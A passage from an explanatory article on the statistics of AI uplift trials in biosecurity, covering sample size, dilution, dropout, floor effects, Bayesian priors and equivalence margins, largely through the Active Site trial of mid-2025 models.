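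In a crossover trial, each person works both with and without the AI system, so differences in ability largely cancel out. If the correlation between people's two results is 0.5, a crossover trial needs a quarter as many people as one with two separate arms, or 53 instead of 212, with each person doing two tasks. This is especially useful with experts, who are scarce and differ greatly in experience.

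A crossover assumes that the first task does not affect the second. People cannot unlearn what a model has taught them, so half should start without AI and half with it, on different tasks of similar difficulty. In the weapons-planning study, the whole crossover group instead wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the comparison between days combines the effect of the model with that of another day's work.

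**Baseline covariates.** Researchers can reduce the number of participants needed by measuring their skills before the trial and adjusting for them in the analysis. For a graded outcome, the reduction is roughly the share of the variation in scores that the measurements explain, so a test that explains a quarter of the variation reduces the number needed by about a quarter.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring AI literacy and subject expertise before randomisation and balancing the arms on both. For practical reasons, Hong and colleagues balanced their arms only on participants' preference for morning or afternoon sessions. They also measured nonverbal reasoning, which predicted success at cell culture in the control arm with an odds ratio of 1.95. If that figure is per standard deviation, reasoning explained only about a tenth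 of the variation. Adjusting for covariates assumes that the researchers chose them in advance and measured them before anyone used the system, because any change that AI access makes to a skill is part of the effect.

Researchers can also use sequential stopping, which means analysing the data partway through and ending the trial if the answer is already clear. Running a one-sided 5% test at the halfway point and again at the end raises the total chance of a false positive to about 8%. Using a threshold of about 3% for each test keeps it at 5%.

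With a margin of 10 points and a 6.6% control rate, such a trial would test after 59 people per arm and again after 118. If the true uplift is zero, it has about a 62% chance of stopping at the first test and uses 81 people per arm on average, compared with 106 for a trial with a single test. The researchers must fix the stopping rule in advance, and they need results from early participants before later ones begin. Active Site's participants all worked during the same eight weeks, so stopping early would have saved little. A trial that stops early also tends to underestimate uplift, because it is more likely to stop when the early results are low by chance.

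METR raises the possibility of a continuous trial that recruits new people as new models come out. Combining their results into one estimate would also require assuming that the models are about equally helpful, which becomes less plausible with each release.

### The dispute over error rates

The calculations so far have mostly used a 5% significance level and 90% power, but researchers disagree about both. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they want uplift trials to use lenient corrections for multiple tests and to have at least 95% power at the 5% level to detect the smallest effect of concern. They note that many journals already expect this much power when they review a study's plans before data collection.

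*Principles and Guidelines*, by contrast, sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI. It gives three reasons: the field is young, researchers have many choices about how to analyse their data, and early false positives could set bad precedents. It allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. It also warns that testing whether AI helps some people more than others takes about four times as many participants as testing the overall effect.

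This table applies each standard to a control rate of 6.6%, using one-sided tests throughout. *Principles and Guidelines* does not specify a level of power in its threshold, so the table gives two:

| Significance level and power | Detect a 10-point uplift | Rule out 10 points if uplift is zero | Rule out 5 points if uplift is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 90% | 172 | 106 | 423 |
| 5% and 95% (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 217 | 134 | 534 |
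| 0.5% and 90% | 298 | 184 | 734 |
| 0.5% and 95% | 357 | 220 | 879 |

Raising power from 90% to 95% takes about a quarter more people, while the stricter threshold takes about three-quarters more. Correcting for multiple tests also requires more people, and a Bonferroni correction for five tasks increases the sample by about half.

The standard of Vaccaro and colleagues is harder to meet when the control rate is low, because their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase. Detecting a fivefold increase with 95% power takes only 44 people per arm if the control rate is 6.6%, but about 4,000 per arm if it is 0.1%.

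If a trial's size is fixed, a stricter significance threshold makes it more likely to miss a real effect. By the simple formula, Active Site's trial had 68% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 at the 5% level, but would have had only 32% at the 0.5% level. A stricter threshold therefore favours a developer that hopes to find no uplift, as does a correction for multiple tests.

The weapons-planning study shows how a cautious rule can miss real effects even in a large trial. Its researchers counted an uplift as material only if it was significant after a Bonferroni correction and the observed increase was at least 10% of the scale. Both conditions had to hold for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Suppose a model's true uplift on some measure is exactly 10% of the scale in both cases. Each observed increase will fall below 10% about half the time by chance, so both will reach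 the threshold in at most half of trials, and in about a quarter if the two results are independent. More participants would not change this. A material uplift on any measure counts against the model, so a trial has more than one chance to detect one. The researchers did find one in the radiological domain.

All of these arguments about thresholds concern tests whose null hypothesis is that uplift is zero. When the null hypothesis is that uplift is dangerous, the two errors swap roles:

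| | Null hypothesis: no uplift | Null hypothesis: uplift is at least the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Error that the significance level limits | Reporting uplift from a model that gives none | Clearing a dangerous model |
| Error that greater power makes rarer | Missing a real uplift | Failing to clear a safe model |

In a non-superiority test, a stricter significance level lowers the public's risk that a dangerous model is declared safe, and higher power lowers the developer's risk that a safe model isn't cleared. Someone who shares the priorities of Vaccaro and colleagues should therefore want a stricter significance level for this test, even though a stricter level makes the ordinary test for uplift more likely to miss a dangerous model.

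With a 6.6% control rate and a margin of 10 percentage points, 220 people per arm are enough to detect a 10-point uplift at the 5% level with 95% power, as Vaccaro and colleagues ask. If the true uplift is zero, the same trial also has a 95% chance of ruling out an uplift of 10 points or more at the 0.5% level. If the true uplift is 2 points, that chance falls to 72%.

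## Errors that make uplift look smaller than it is

A larger trial narrows the confidence interval but does not correct errors that pull the estimate towards zero. Some volunteers in the AI arm may hardly use the chatbot, some in the control arm may use one at home, and the task may be so hard that nobody finishes it. Each of these makes the two arms' results more alike. Researchers who hope to find uplift have good reason to prevent such errors, but a developer who hopes to rule it out benefits from them, because a non-superiority test is easier to pass when the estimate is too low.

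Some errors don't make uplift look smaller. If graders score plans erratically without favouring either arm, the average difference stays the same but the interval widens, which makes it harder to show that the uplift is small. With a pass-or-fail endpoint, though, random errors also shrink the difference. If assessors record one success in ten as a failure and one failure in ten as a success, a 10-point uplift appears as 8 points. A few errors exaggerate uplift, such as when people in the control arm resent missing out and stop trying.

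### Whether the trial could have shown an effect

A careless trial lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common rules for drug regulators and drug companies, uses the term in its E10 guideline (2000).

A trial that finds a real difference has shown that it has assay sensitivity, the ability to detect such a difference. When a trial finds no difference, it may have lacked that ability. Two drugs can look equally good because both work, because neither does, or because the patients didn't take their pills. The guideline lists poor compliance, other medicines taken during the trial, and patients who would have recovered anyway among the causes of reduced assay sensitivity. The first two have close counterparts in uplift trials, where people may not use the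 AI system they were given or may use one they were not supposed to have.

A drug company can check assay sensitivity by adding a placebo arm. Uplift researchers could add an arm with help that almost certainly works, such as an expert who answers questions. If people with an expert did no better than the control arm, the trial was very unlikely to detect help from a chatbot. Active Site's laboratory trial had no such arm. Its cell culture results suggest some sensitivity, since the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner and, within the control arm, people with better nonverbal reasoning succeeded more often. The core sequence had nine successes in total, so its results are much weaker evidence of sensitivity.

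People who run uplift trials recognise these problems. Paskov and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had worked on trials in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labour. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the interviews repeatedly showed that the usual assumptions of a randomised trial conflict with how AI systems and their users behave. Models change quickly, people's ordinary skills shift, some participants know far more about AI than others, and it is hard to keep the control arm from using AI.

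### Unused AI and contaminated controls

When people do not stick to their assigned arm, the trial dilutes the effect. If the AI system helps only those who use it, and helps all of them equally, then

observed uplift = true uplift × (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the control arm)

For example, if 10% of people complete a task without AI and 20% complete it with AI, the true uplift is 10 points. If only 80% of the AI arm use the system, that arm's success rate is 18%. If 5% of the control arm use it too, that arm's rate is 10.5%. The trial then shows an uplift of 7.5 points, which is 10 × (0.80 − 0.05).

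With 100 people per arm, dilution lowers the chance of detecting any uplift in this example from 64% to 45%, using a one-sided 5% test. It also raises the chance of wrongly ruling out an uplift of 10 points:

| People per arm | Everyone keeps to their arm | 80% use AI in one arm, 5% in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 13% |
| 400 | 5% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 49% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 97% |

Larger trials do worse because they narrow the confidence interval around an estimate of uplift that is too low. A developer with 5,000 people per arm would almost always clear a model whose true uplift reaches the margin.

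Researchers who know how many people used AI in each arm can reverse the formula. Dividing 7.5 by 0.75 recovers the 10 points, and dividing the limits of the confidence interval by 0.75 gives a rough interval for the effect of using the system, not just having access to it. The effect of use is often more relevant to safety decisions, because an attacker who turns to a chatbot has chosen to use it.

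Contamination was probably a small problem in Active Site's trial. Hong and colleagues report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. The arms worked in separate rooms, and software logged their browsing. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control arm admitted to using AI tools, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Counting all four as full users raises the 95% upper limit for the core sequence only from 6.9 to 7.3 points.

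Survey answers may understate the problem, because people do not like to admit breaking rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants in an uplift trial can use a commercial chatbot after hours, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug elsewhere. Participants who know each other can also pass on what a model told them. Firewalls cannot remove AI-written text from ordinary web pages, but it is debatable whether this counts as contamination, since such pages belong in the baseline if they are already available to everyone.

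How much the AI arm used the models is less certain. Over the eight weeks, individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Nobody can say exactly how much use is enough. But with the four controls counted as full users, the formula gives a corrected upper limit above 10 points if fewer than about 74% of the AI arm made real use of the models.

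### Weak use, short training and refusals

People can use a model every day and still get little from it. Active Site's AI arm averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% of its members never uploaded an image, even though photographs of cells or equipment could have helped a model find the problem. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People in the AI arm became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping, while people in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

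All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to arms. The training covered general skills, such as using image tools and checking for invented facts, but included no examples from the study's tasks. Someone planning an attack could practise for months, so the trial may understate the uplift that person would get.

Hong and colleagues tested whether heavier users did better at cell culture and found no significant link. The odds ratio was 1.39 for use per session (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for images uploaded (0.59 to 1.52). They regard this as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of use and success. The evidence is weak because the first interval includes a near-tripling of the odds. They also did not randomize how much people used the models. Someone whose cells keep dying has more questions to ask,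 which could hide a benefit from using the models.

Other results suggest that better users would have gained more. In Zhang and colleagues' study of computer-based biology tasks, the models alone often outscored the novices using them. METR points out in an essay on the Active Site trial that such trials measure a model's capability together with people's ability to use it, and adds that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. Unskilled users and missing tools could each lead a trial to underestimate what the model will eventually enable.

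A run-in period would reduce this problem. In drug trials, researchers sometimes give all the volunteers a practice treatment first and enrol only those who take it reliably. Uplift researchers could similarly set a practice task and enrol only people who get useful answers from a model. This does not bias the comparison, because the selection comes before randomisation, but the result would then describe novices who are competent with AI rather than novices in general.

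*STREAM* cautions that incentives may also dramatically affect performance. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. This is a reasonable way to keep participants attending, but it cannot reproduce the persistence of someone determined to do harm.

If the model refuses to answer, the trial measures its safeguards along with its capability. This is appropriate for a claim about the public product, but misleading for a claim that the model itself is harmless, because attackers may get round the safeguards or steal the model. If refusals stopped 30% of participants from getting any help, a 10-point uplift would appear as 7 points. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, but a classifier is a separate filter on questions and answers, so a model without one may still refuse because of its training.

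### People who leave, and two ways to count them

Twenty-five of Active Site's 153 participants left early or attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions, 13 in the AI arm and 12 in the control arm. Researchers can include such participants in the analysis or exclude them.

The full analysis set includes everyone in the arm they were assigned to, whatever happened afterwards. This preserves the benefit of randomisation, but people who stopped coming gained little from either condition, so including them makes the measured effect smaller. The per-protocol set includes only people who followed the rules well enough, which in this trial left 64 in each arm. An independent committee decided who qualified without knowing which arm anyone was in.

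On the cell culture task, the two analyses fell on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold. The interval for the per-protocol set uses Newcombe's method:

| Analysis | Control arm | AI arm | Risk difference (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Regular attenders | 40 of 64 | 51 of 64 | 17.2 points (1.5 to 31.8) | 0.025 |

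The gap between the estimates is about what dilution would produce. Regular attenders made up 84% of the participants, and 84% of 17.2 is 14.4. The data cannot show that dilution is the whole explanation.

Researchers who want to show that a treatment works usually prefer the full analysis set because its errors tend to make the effect look smaller, which makes their claim harder to support. Those errors make it easier to claim that an effect is small. A developer who reports only the full set could therefore clear a dangerous model because dropouts made its uplift look smaller than it is.

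However, the per-protocol set can also mislead, because access to AI may affect who stays in the trial. Suppose there are 100 people in each arm, half strong and half weak. Without AI, 60% of the strong people and 10% of the weak ones succeed, and AI raises both rates by 10 percentage points. In the control arm, 30 of the 50 weak people give up and therefore fail. In the AI arm, everybody stays because the chatbot helps them continue.

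Counting everyone, 32 of 100 people in the control arm succeed and 45 of 100 in the AI arm, an uplift of 13 points. The per-protocol analysis counts only those who stayed, which gives 32 of 70 (46%) in the control arm and 45 of 100 (45%) in the AI arm. This makes a helpful system look useless because the people left in the control arm are mostly strong, while the AI arm is still mixed. If weak people had given up in the AI arm instead, the per-protocol analysis would have exaggerated the uplift.

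A claim that uplift is below the margin should therefore pass in both analyses. Active Site's core-sequence result does so with a margin of 10 points. A claim that passes both could still be wrong, because neither analysis measures what the people who left would have done had they stayed. None of the 25 who left completed the core sequence. If two of the 13 in the AI arm had stayed and completed it, and none of the 12 in the control arm had, the 95% upper limit among all participants would have risen from 6.9 points to 10.2, which is above the margin.

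Active Site's per-protocol set also did little to exclude participants who rarely used the models. A participant counted as engaged after one recorded interaction with the assigned tools, and a web search or a training session was enough. Someone who attended every day but almost never consulted a model could still qualify.

### Tasks that are too hard, too easy or incomplete

When almost everybody fails, an AI system has little room to show its value. This is called a floor effect. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the other end, when nearly everyone succeeds anyway. The table shows how the same benefit, a doubling of the odds of success, would appear on tasks of different difficulty:

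| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 point |
| 6.6% | 12.4% | 5.8 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 points |

Active Site gives the low completion rate as a reason for looking at the individual tasks, where success rates closer to 50% make differences easier to detect. It attributes the low rate partly to the short timetable. The sessions add up to 156 hours, so a person who needed 200 hours with AI and 400 without would count as a failure in both arms. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials for this reason. They also set an easier milestone for each task before the trial, and the AI arm reached it more often on every task except virus production.

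A small difference in percentage points may be accurate if the real task is as hard as the trial. It understates uplift if the trial is harder, perhaps because its deadline is tighter or its rules are stricter. In Active Site's trial, participants in both arms could not email anyone or post questions on a forum, although an attacker could.

A trial can also miss uplift by leaving out the stages where AI would help most. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project, so any help AI gives with setting up a laboratory, finding suppliers or managing the project could not affect the results. A margin can account for the missing stages only if someone estimates how much AI helps with them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

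### What the transcripts showed

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and RAND published the most detailed examination of why AI did not help more in Active Site's trial. They reconstructed participants' timelines from the trial's records and analysed participants' conversations with the models. They first looked at a part of the cloning task that needs no manual skill: choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list of 17 and the right method for joining them. They expected language models to be particularly useful here, and laboratory notebooks recorded participants' choices.

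In the original data, participants seemed to manage this step well. Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those were recorded as requesting the right ones. Only 12 people completed the whole task, so most failures appeared to happen during the lab work.

The notebooks told a different story. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues reclassified everyone by what they used in their final attempt:

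| Outcome in the AI arm | People |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method | 29 |
| Completed the cloning task | 12 |

The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), compared with 12 out of 56 (21%) if everyone had been in a position to succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues say "as high as" because those who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench. The people who chose correctly may have been more capable.

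The way this step was originally recorded could also have hidden a difference between the arms. Hong and colleagues reported that both arms requested the correct materials at similar rates, but anyone who requested enough materials would have met that criterion, whether or not they understood which ones to use.

Models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts, and they handled badly written prompts much better. Better handling of prompts may matter as much as fewer mistakes, because novices often do not know what to ask or which details to include. The notebook counts do not measure bad advice, since some participants may have ignored a correct answer. They also cover only the AI arm, so they do not provide a new estimate of uplift.

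### How long an upper limit lasts

The upper limit on uplift from a trial applies only to the models that participants used, because the confidence interval accounts for chance in the results but not for improvements in later models.

A rough projection for the cloning task shows how quickly the limit could become outdated. In the trial, 16% of the AI arm and 18% of the control arm completed the task, and the 95% upper limit for uplift was 9.2 points. If a better model had corrected the 31 people who used the wrong pieces or the wrong method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the AI arm's success rate would have risen to 32%. That is an uplift of 14 points, well above the limit. If only half as many of them had succeeded, the uplift would have been 5.5 points, which is within the limit. Both figures assume that the better model corrects every wrong choice.

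The original interval described the mid-2025 models, so this doesn't make it wrong. The available models also changed during the trial, as participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The result is therefore an average over a changing set of models, weighted towards the older ones. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version for this reason. That makes the treatment clearer, but the result goes out of date just as quickly.

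Hong and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, six months after the last session. METR's essay proposes running a trial about every six months, with faster benchmark tests for models released in between. The proposal requires that developers be able to strengthen safeguards after a release if a trial finds a problem. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies.

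Between trials, researchers can ask a new model the questions recorded in the last trial. If the new model repeats the errors that held people back, the last trial's limit on uplift is still somewhat informative. If it avoids them, the developer should stop relying on that limit. This test is easy to run, but it cannot show how a conversation would have continued after a better answer. It also cannot prove that uplift has risen, because people given correct advice may still get stuck at the next step.

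The control arm's results should stay valid longer, since they show what novices can do without AI. METR's essay describes this baseline as one of the trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed about it. But researchers planning a new trial should still run a new control arm, because the internet and people's skills also change.

### Small averages and exceptional users

A correct estimate of the average uplift can hide large gains for a few people. If AI access adds 60 percentage points to the success rate of one person in 20 and nothing for everyone else, the average uplift is 3 points. A large enough trial would correctly rule out an average uplift of 5 points. But if the people who attempt attacks resemble the one in 20, their uplift would be far larger than that.

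A two-arm trial can't identify which participants AI helped, because each participant works either with AI or without it. Nobody knows what the four people who completed Active Site's core sequence with AI would have done without it. The risk difference can't identify them either, because a small difference could mean that AI helped hardly anyone, or that it helped many people and hindered nearly as many.

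The success rates limit how many people could have succeeded only because of AI. These people are a subset of those who finish with AI, so their share cannot exceed the AI arm's true success rate. For the core sequence, the observed rate was 5.2%, with a 95% interval extending to 12.6%. The data are thus compatible with anywhere from no novices to about one in eight gaining the ability to finish, with a similar number losing it at the upper end. On cell culture, the observed rates are compatible with 14% to 45% of people succeeding only because of AI.

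Very rare users may not appear in a trial. If one novice in 100 could finish the task only with AI, an arm of 77 people would include no such novice 46% of the time.

Hong and colleagues tested whether the uplift on cell culture depended on nonverbal reasoning, experience of biology or experience with language models, and found no significant differences (p = 0.90, 0.27 and 0.12). But these tests had little power. In a trial of this size split into two equal groups, the uplift in one group would have to exceed the uplift in the other by about 30 points for the difference to be significant. So the trial doesn't rule out that experienced AI users gain more than beginners.

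The more direct approach is to recruit the people whose uplift is the concern. Active Site's trial covered only novices, not people with partial training, who might need a model's help with only one or two steps. METR argues in an essay that researchers should start piloting trials of expert uplift now, but acknowledges that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define in novel research. A crossover trial with several matched tasks per person could reveal large individual gains if each person does enough tasks to distinguish a real gain from chance.

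Researchers could also decide in advance to compare the best performers in each arm, for example the top tenth of scores. In a trial the size of Active Site's, the top tenth would be seven or eight people per arm, so the comparison would be imprecise. Choosing the high scorers after seeing the results is worse, because even two identical arms will each have a few people who did far better than the rest.

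## Interval, test or both

A research team that has kept such errors small can report its result as a confidence interval for the uplift, a verdict on whether the uplift is below a margin, or both. Anyone with the interval and a margin can work out the verdict. Researchers dispute who should choose the margin, when they should choose it, and whether a paper should give a verdict at all.

### The case for intervals

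Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019) made the best-known attack on classifying results as significant or non-significant in *Scientists rise up against statistical significance*, a comment in *Nature* that more than 800 other researchers signed. They wanted an end to hyped claims and to the dismissal of effects that might be crucial. According to *Down with dichotomous statistical significance* (2019), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), they argued that "dichotomania" leads scientists and editors to favour results that cross a threshold. They proposed renaming confidence intervals "compatibility intervals".

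If 14 of 200 people in the control arm succeed and 22 of 200 in the AI arm do, the 95% interval for the difference has an upper end of 9.8 points, and the trial rules out an uplift of 10 points at the 2.5% level. If 23 people in the AI arm succeed, the upper end is 10.4 points, and the trial doesn't rule out that uplift. A paper that gave only the test result would therefore report opposite conclusions from almost identical evidence about the model.

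A verdict is also of little use to a reader with a different margin. In the invented trials with 1,000 people per arm, an AI arm with 105 successes and one with 150 both passed a test with a 10-point margin. The upper ends of their 90% intervals were 2.7 and 7.4 points. A government that worried about anything above 5 points would need those intervals to know that it should accept only the first result.

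A confidence interval also shows how precise the estimate is. Two trials may both fail to rule out an uplift of 10 points, one because the uplift is close to 10 and the other because it had only five people per arm. The width of the interval shows which is the case.

### The case for tests

Lakens and other defenders of testing value planned tests because they limit false claims. If a developer registers a margin of 10 points and a 5% level, then in about one trial in 20 it will wrongly clear a model whose true uplift is 10 points. There is no such limit when a developer publishes an interval and then calls it "reassuring", because nobody knows which intervals it would have found worrying.

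A release decision is also a yes or a no. Someone who sees upper limits of 9.8 and 10.4 points and releases only the first model has used a cut-off, even if the paper didn't state one. If the paper leaves it out, people choose it in a meeting that outsiders can't observe.

Intervals can be read carelessly too. Many people check only whether an interval includes zero, which reduces it to an ordinary significance test. They then read an interval from −4 to 14 points as "no effect", the same mistake that critics of testing complain about.

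The critics reply, with good reason, that the developer's commitment comes from the registered margin rather than the test. Researchers can register a margin and a decision rule, publish the interval, and let everyone check whether they followed the rule. The test adds a p-value, which readers rarely need once they have the interval and the margin.

Amrhein, Greenland and McShane have a weaker reply to the point about decisions. They objected to using confidence intervals, as well as p-values, to sort results into categories. Taken literally, that would also forbid comparing the upper limit with a margin, and would leave a developer with no rule. However, BioCentury's *Nature Comment* (2019) reports that they want researchers never to judge a hypothesis "based solely on significance thresholds", which would allow a threshold alongside other evidence. When John Ioannidis argued against giving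 up statistical significance, Amrhein, Gelman and colleagues (2019) replied in a letter to *JAMA*, a medical journal, that giving it up was sensible and practical. It may well be practical for a scientist, who can wait for more data before drawing a conclusion, but a developer with a finished model has to decide what to do with it in the meantime.

The two sides therefore disagree less about uplift trials than about science in general. A developer who reports an interval without registering a margin can call any result small. Readers need the interval as well as the verdict to apply their own standard, and publishing both takes one extra sentence.

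### The probability that uplift exceeds the margin

Neither a confidence interval nor an equivalence test gives the probability that the uplift is above the margin, which is probably the first number a decision-maker would ask for. A Bayesian analysis does, but it requires a prior.

A decision-maker can use the probability directly. If clearing a dangerous model would be 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, restricting the model is the better choice whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above 5%. Someone who puts the ratio at 99 to 1 would restrict it above 1%.

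In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues report the probability that AI access helps at all (78% for the core sequence and 85.5% for a "typical" task), but not the probability that it helps by more than a given amount. Readers can estimate the second probability from the published credible intervals by assuming that the logarithm of the risk ratio is normally distributed, an assumption that reproduces the 78% figure. The estimated probability that AI access more than doubles success is then about 7% for the core sequence and 13% for a typical task. Both estimates depend on the pooled model that Hong and colleagues chose after the trial.

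### What the prior does when successes are few

Without pooling, the core sequence has only nine successes, and the prior then matters a great deal. Take three people who see the same result, a risk ratio of 0.79 with a standard error of 0.65 on the logarithmic scale. One has no prior opinion about the ratio. A sceptic was 95% sure before the trial that it lay between one half and 2. A third person expected a ratio of 2.25, as the median forecasts for this trial implied, and was 95% sure that it lay between 1 and 5. (The width of that range is invented.)

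| Prior | Probability of a ratio above 2, before the trial | Median ratio after the trial | Probability of a ratio above 2, after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Undefined | 0.79 | 8% |
| Sceptic | 2.5% | 0.95 | 1% |
| Expected uplift | 61% | 1.66 | 30% |

With a 5% rule, the sceptic would clear the model and the other two would restrict it. The sceptic would have cleared it even without a trial, since their prior probability of 2.5% was already below 5%. With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, all three would put the probability below 0.01%, and the choice of prior would hardly matter.

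The 8% in the top row is also the p-value of the non-superiority test for a ratio of 2, calculated by the logarithmic method. The two calculations are identical when the prior is flat on the logarithmic scale, so a Bayesian analysis gives a different answer only to the extent that its prior is informative.

Priors matter even more when nobody in one arm succeeds. Suppose four of 77 people succeed with AI and none of 76 without it. Two common priors, both of which statisticians regard as nearly neutral, give different results. One treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, which has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to each arm. The resulting average rate is about 5 times as high with AI as without it. The other, the Jeffreys prior, adds half a success and half a failure to each arm, and the resulting average rate is about 9 times as high with AI.

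Hong and colleagues describe their priors as "weakly informative", meaning they gently keep estimates within a reasonable range. Their published code lets others check the exact choices. However, the paper's sensitivity analyses compare different model structures rather than different priors. A developer that can choose its prior after seeing the data has the same freedom as one that can choose its margin at that point. Researchers who plan a Bayesian safety claim should register the prior and also report the result for a prior that expects substantial uplift.

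### Kruschke's region of practical equivalence

The psychologist John Kruschke proposed a Bayesian decision rule that resembles an equivalence test. Kruschke (2018), in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation*, defines a region of practical equivalence (ROPE) as the range of effects too close to the null value to matter in practice. *A new Bayesian two-sample t-test for effect size estimation under uncertainty* (2019) quotes Kruschke's list of other names for this idea, including "smallest effect size of interest" and "good-enough belt".

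The rule compares this region with the 95% highest density interval, the narrowest range that contains 95% of the probability once the data are taken into account. Kruschke set out the possible outcomes on the blog Doing Bayesian Data Analysis (2013). If the interval lies completely inside the region, researchers accept the null value for practical purposes, and if it lies completely outside, they reject it. Otherwise they withhold judgement. Accepting the null value means believing that the effect is somewhere in the region, not that it is exactly zero.

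For a safety claim, the region can include every uplift below the margin. With a flat prior, the rule then gives about the same result as a non-superiority test at the 2.5% level.

*The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it* (Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues, 2024) shows that the rule's verdict can depend on the scale, because the narrowest interval on one scale isn't the narrowest on another. This flaw matters for ratios, which researchers can analyse directly or as logarithms. For a typical task in the Active Site trial, with the same bell-curve assumption as before, the highest density interval runs from 0.65 to 2.44 if researchers work with the ratio itself, and from 0.74 to 2.62 if they work with its logarithm and convert back. With a margin of 2.5, they would therefore clear the models using the first interval but reach no verdict using the second. The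 probability that the ratio exceeds 2.5 is about 3.5% on both scales, so a decision based on that probability avoids the problem.

### Bayes factors

Other Bayesians prefer to report how far the data should shift people's opinions. They use a Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds of one hypothesis against another. The software package *baymedr* (2019) calculates Bayes factors for superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority trials. For the core sequence, the data multiply the odds that the ratio is below 2 by about 3.1 for the sceptic and 3.7 for the person who expected uplift. These similar factors make the two seem to agree, although the sceptic still puts the probability of a ratio above 2 at 1% and the other person puts it at 30%.

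This makes Bayes factors useful for describing evidence but risky as a rule for releasing models. Researchers often treat a factor above 3 as enough evidence for a claim. By that standard, the trial would support the claim that uplift was less than a doubling, even for someone who still saw a 30% chance that it was more. The trial would not meet a stricter threshold of 10.

Linde and colleagues compared the methods in simulations. According to *Preprint*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post about the study, they found that TOST and Kruschke's rule were "maximally conservative" in small samples, while Bayes factors could still tell some equivalent groups from different ones. They therefore recommended Bayes factors. A 2021 reply, *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated the simulations and argued that each method can reproduce the others' decisions almost exactly if researchers adjust its threshold.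 On this account, Bayes factors do better in small samples because their usual thresholds allow more false claims of equivalence. In an uplift trial, a false claim of equivalence means clearing a dangerous model, so a developer shouldn't choose a method because it makes equivalence easier to claim from small samples.

### The tightest margin that the data rule out

A team that has no agreed margin can report the smallest margin at which the trial would pass an equivalence test.

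Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, studied language models rather than people. Ferrara altered part of a model's internal computation in some runs, left it unaltered in others, and asked the model whether anything had changed. Ferrara then measured how often an altered run got a higher "something changed" score than an unaltered one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, and the result over 11,216 pairs of runs was about 50.07%.

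With so many pairs, an ordinary test might find a difference from 50% that was far too small to matter. Ferrara therefore calculated

tightest margin = (estimate − 50%) + z × standard error

where z depends on the significance level and is 1.645 for a 5% test. The answer was 0.15 percentage points, so the models did at most very slightly better than guessing. If Ferrara used the 5% level, the standard error was about 0.05 points.

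The paper also reports a p-value below 0.0001 for this bound, which is puzzling because the p-value at the tightest margin equals the chosen significance level by construction. A 5% test would give 0.05, so the smaller figure must come from a much stricter level or a wider margin. Anyone who reports such a bound should also give the significance level.

Ferrara argues that the method removes the researcher's choice of margin. This is an advantage, and the bound preserves the test's error rate. *REACT to NHST* (2023) describes a related quantity, the "empirical equivalence bound", which is also calculated only from the data.

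But someone still has to decide whether the bound is small. In an uplift trial, it is the upper limit of the 90% interval, which was 5.4 points for Active Site's core sequence and 25.9 points for cell culture. "The trial rules out uplifts above 25.9 points" is true and sounds reassuring, even though an uplift of 25 points would alarm most people. This is why *baymedr* insists that researchers fix the equivalence interval before they analyse the data. Researchers can follow both this advice and Ferrara's method if they call the result a bound and use "equivalent" only for margins that they registered.

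Ferrara's bound is also easier to trust than most, because a model trained to report such changes scored almost perfectly on the same test. The other models' low scores were therefore not due to a test that couldn't detect anything. Few uplift trials have a comparable check.

### What current guidance recommends

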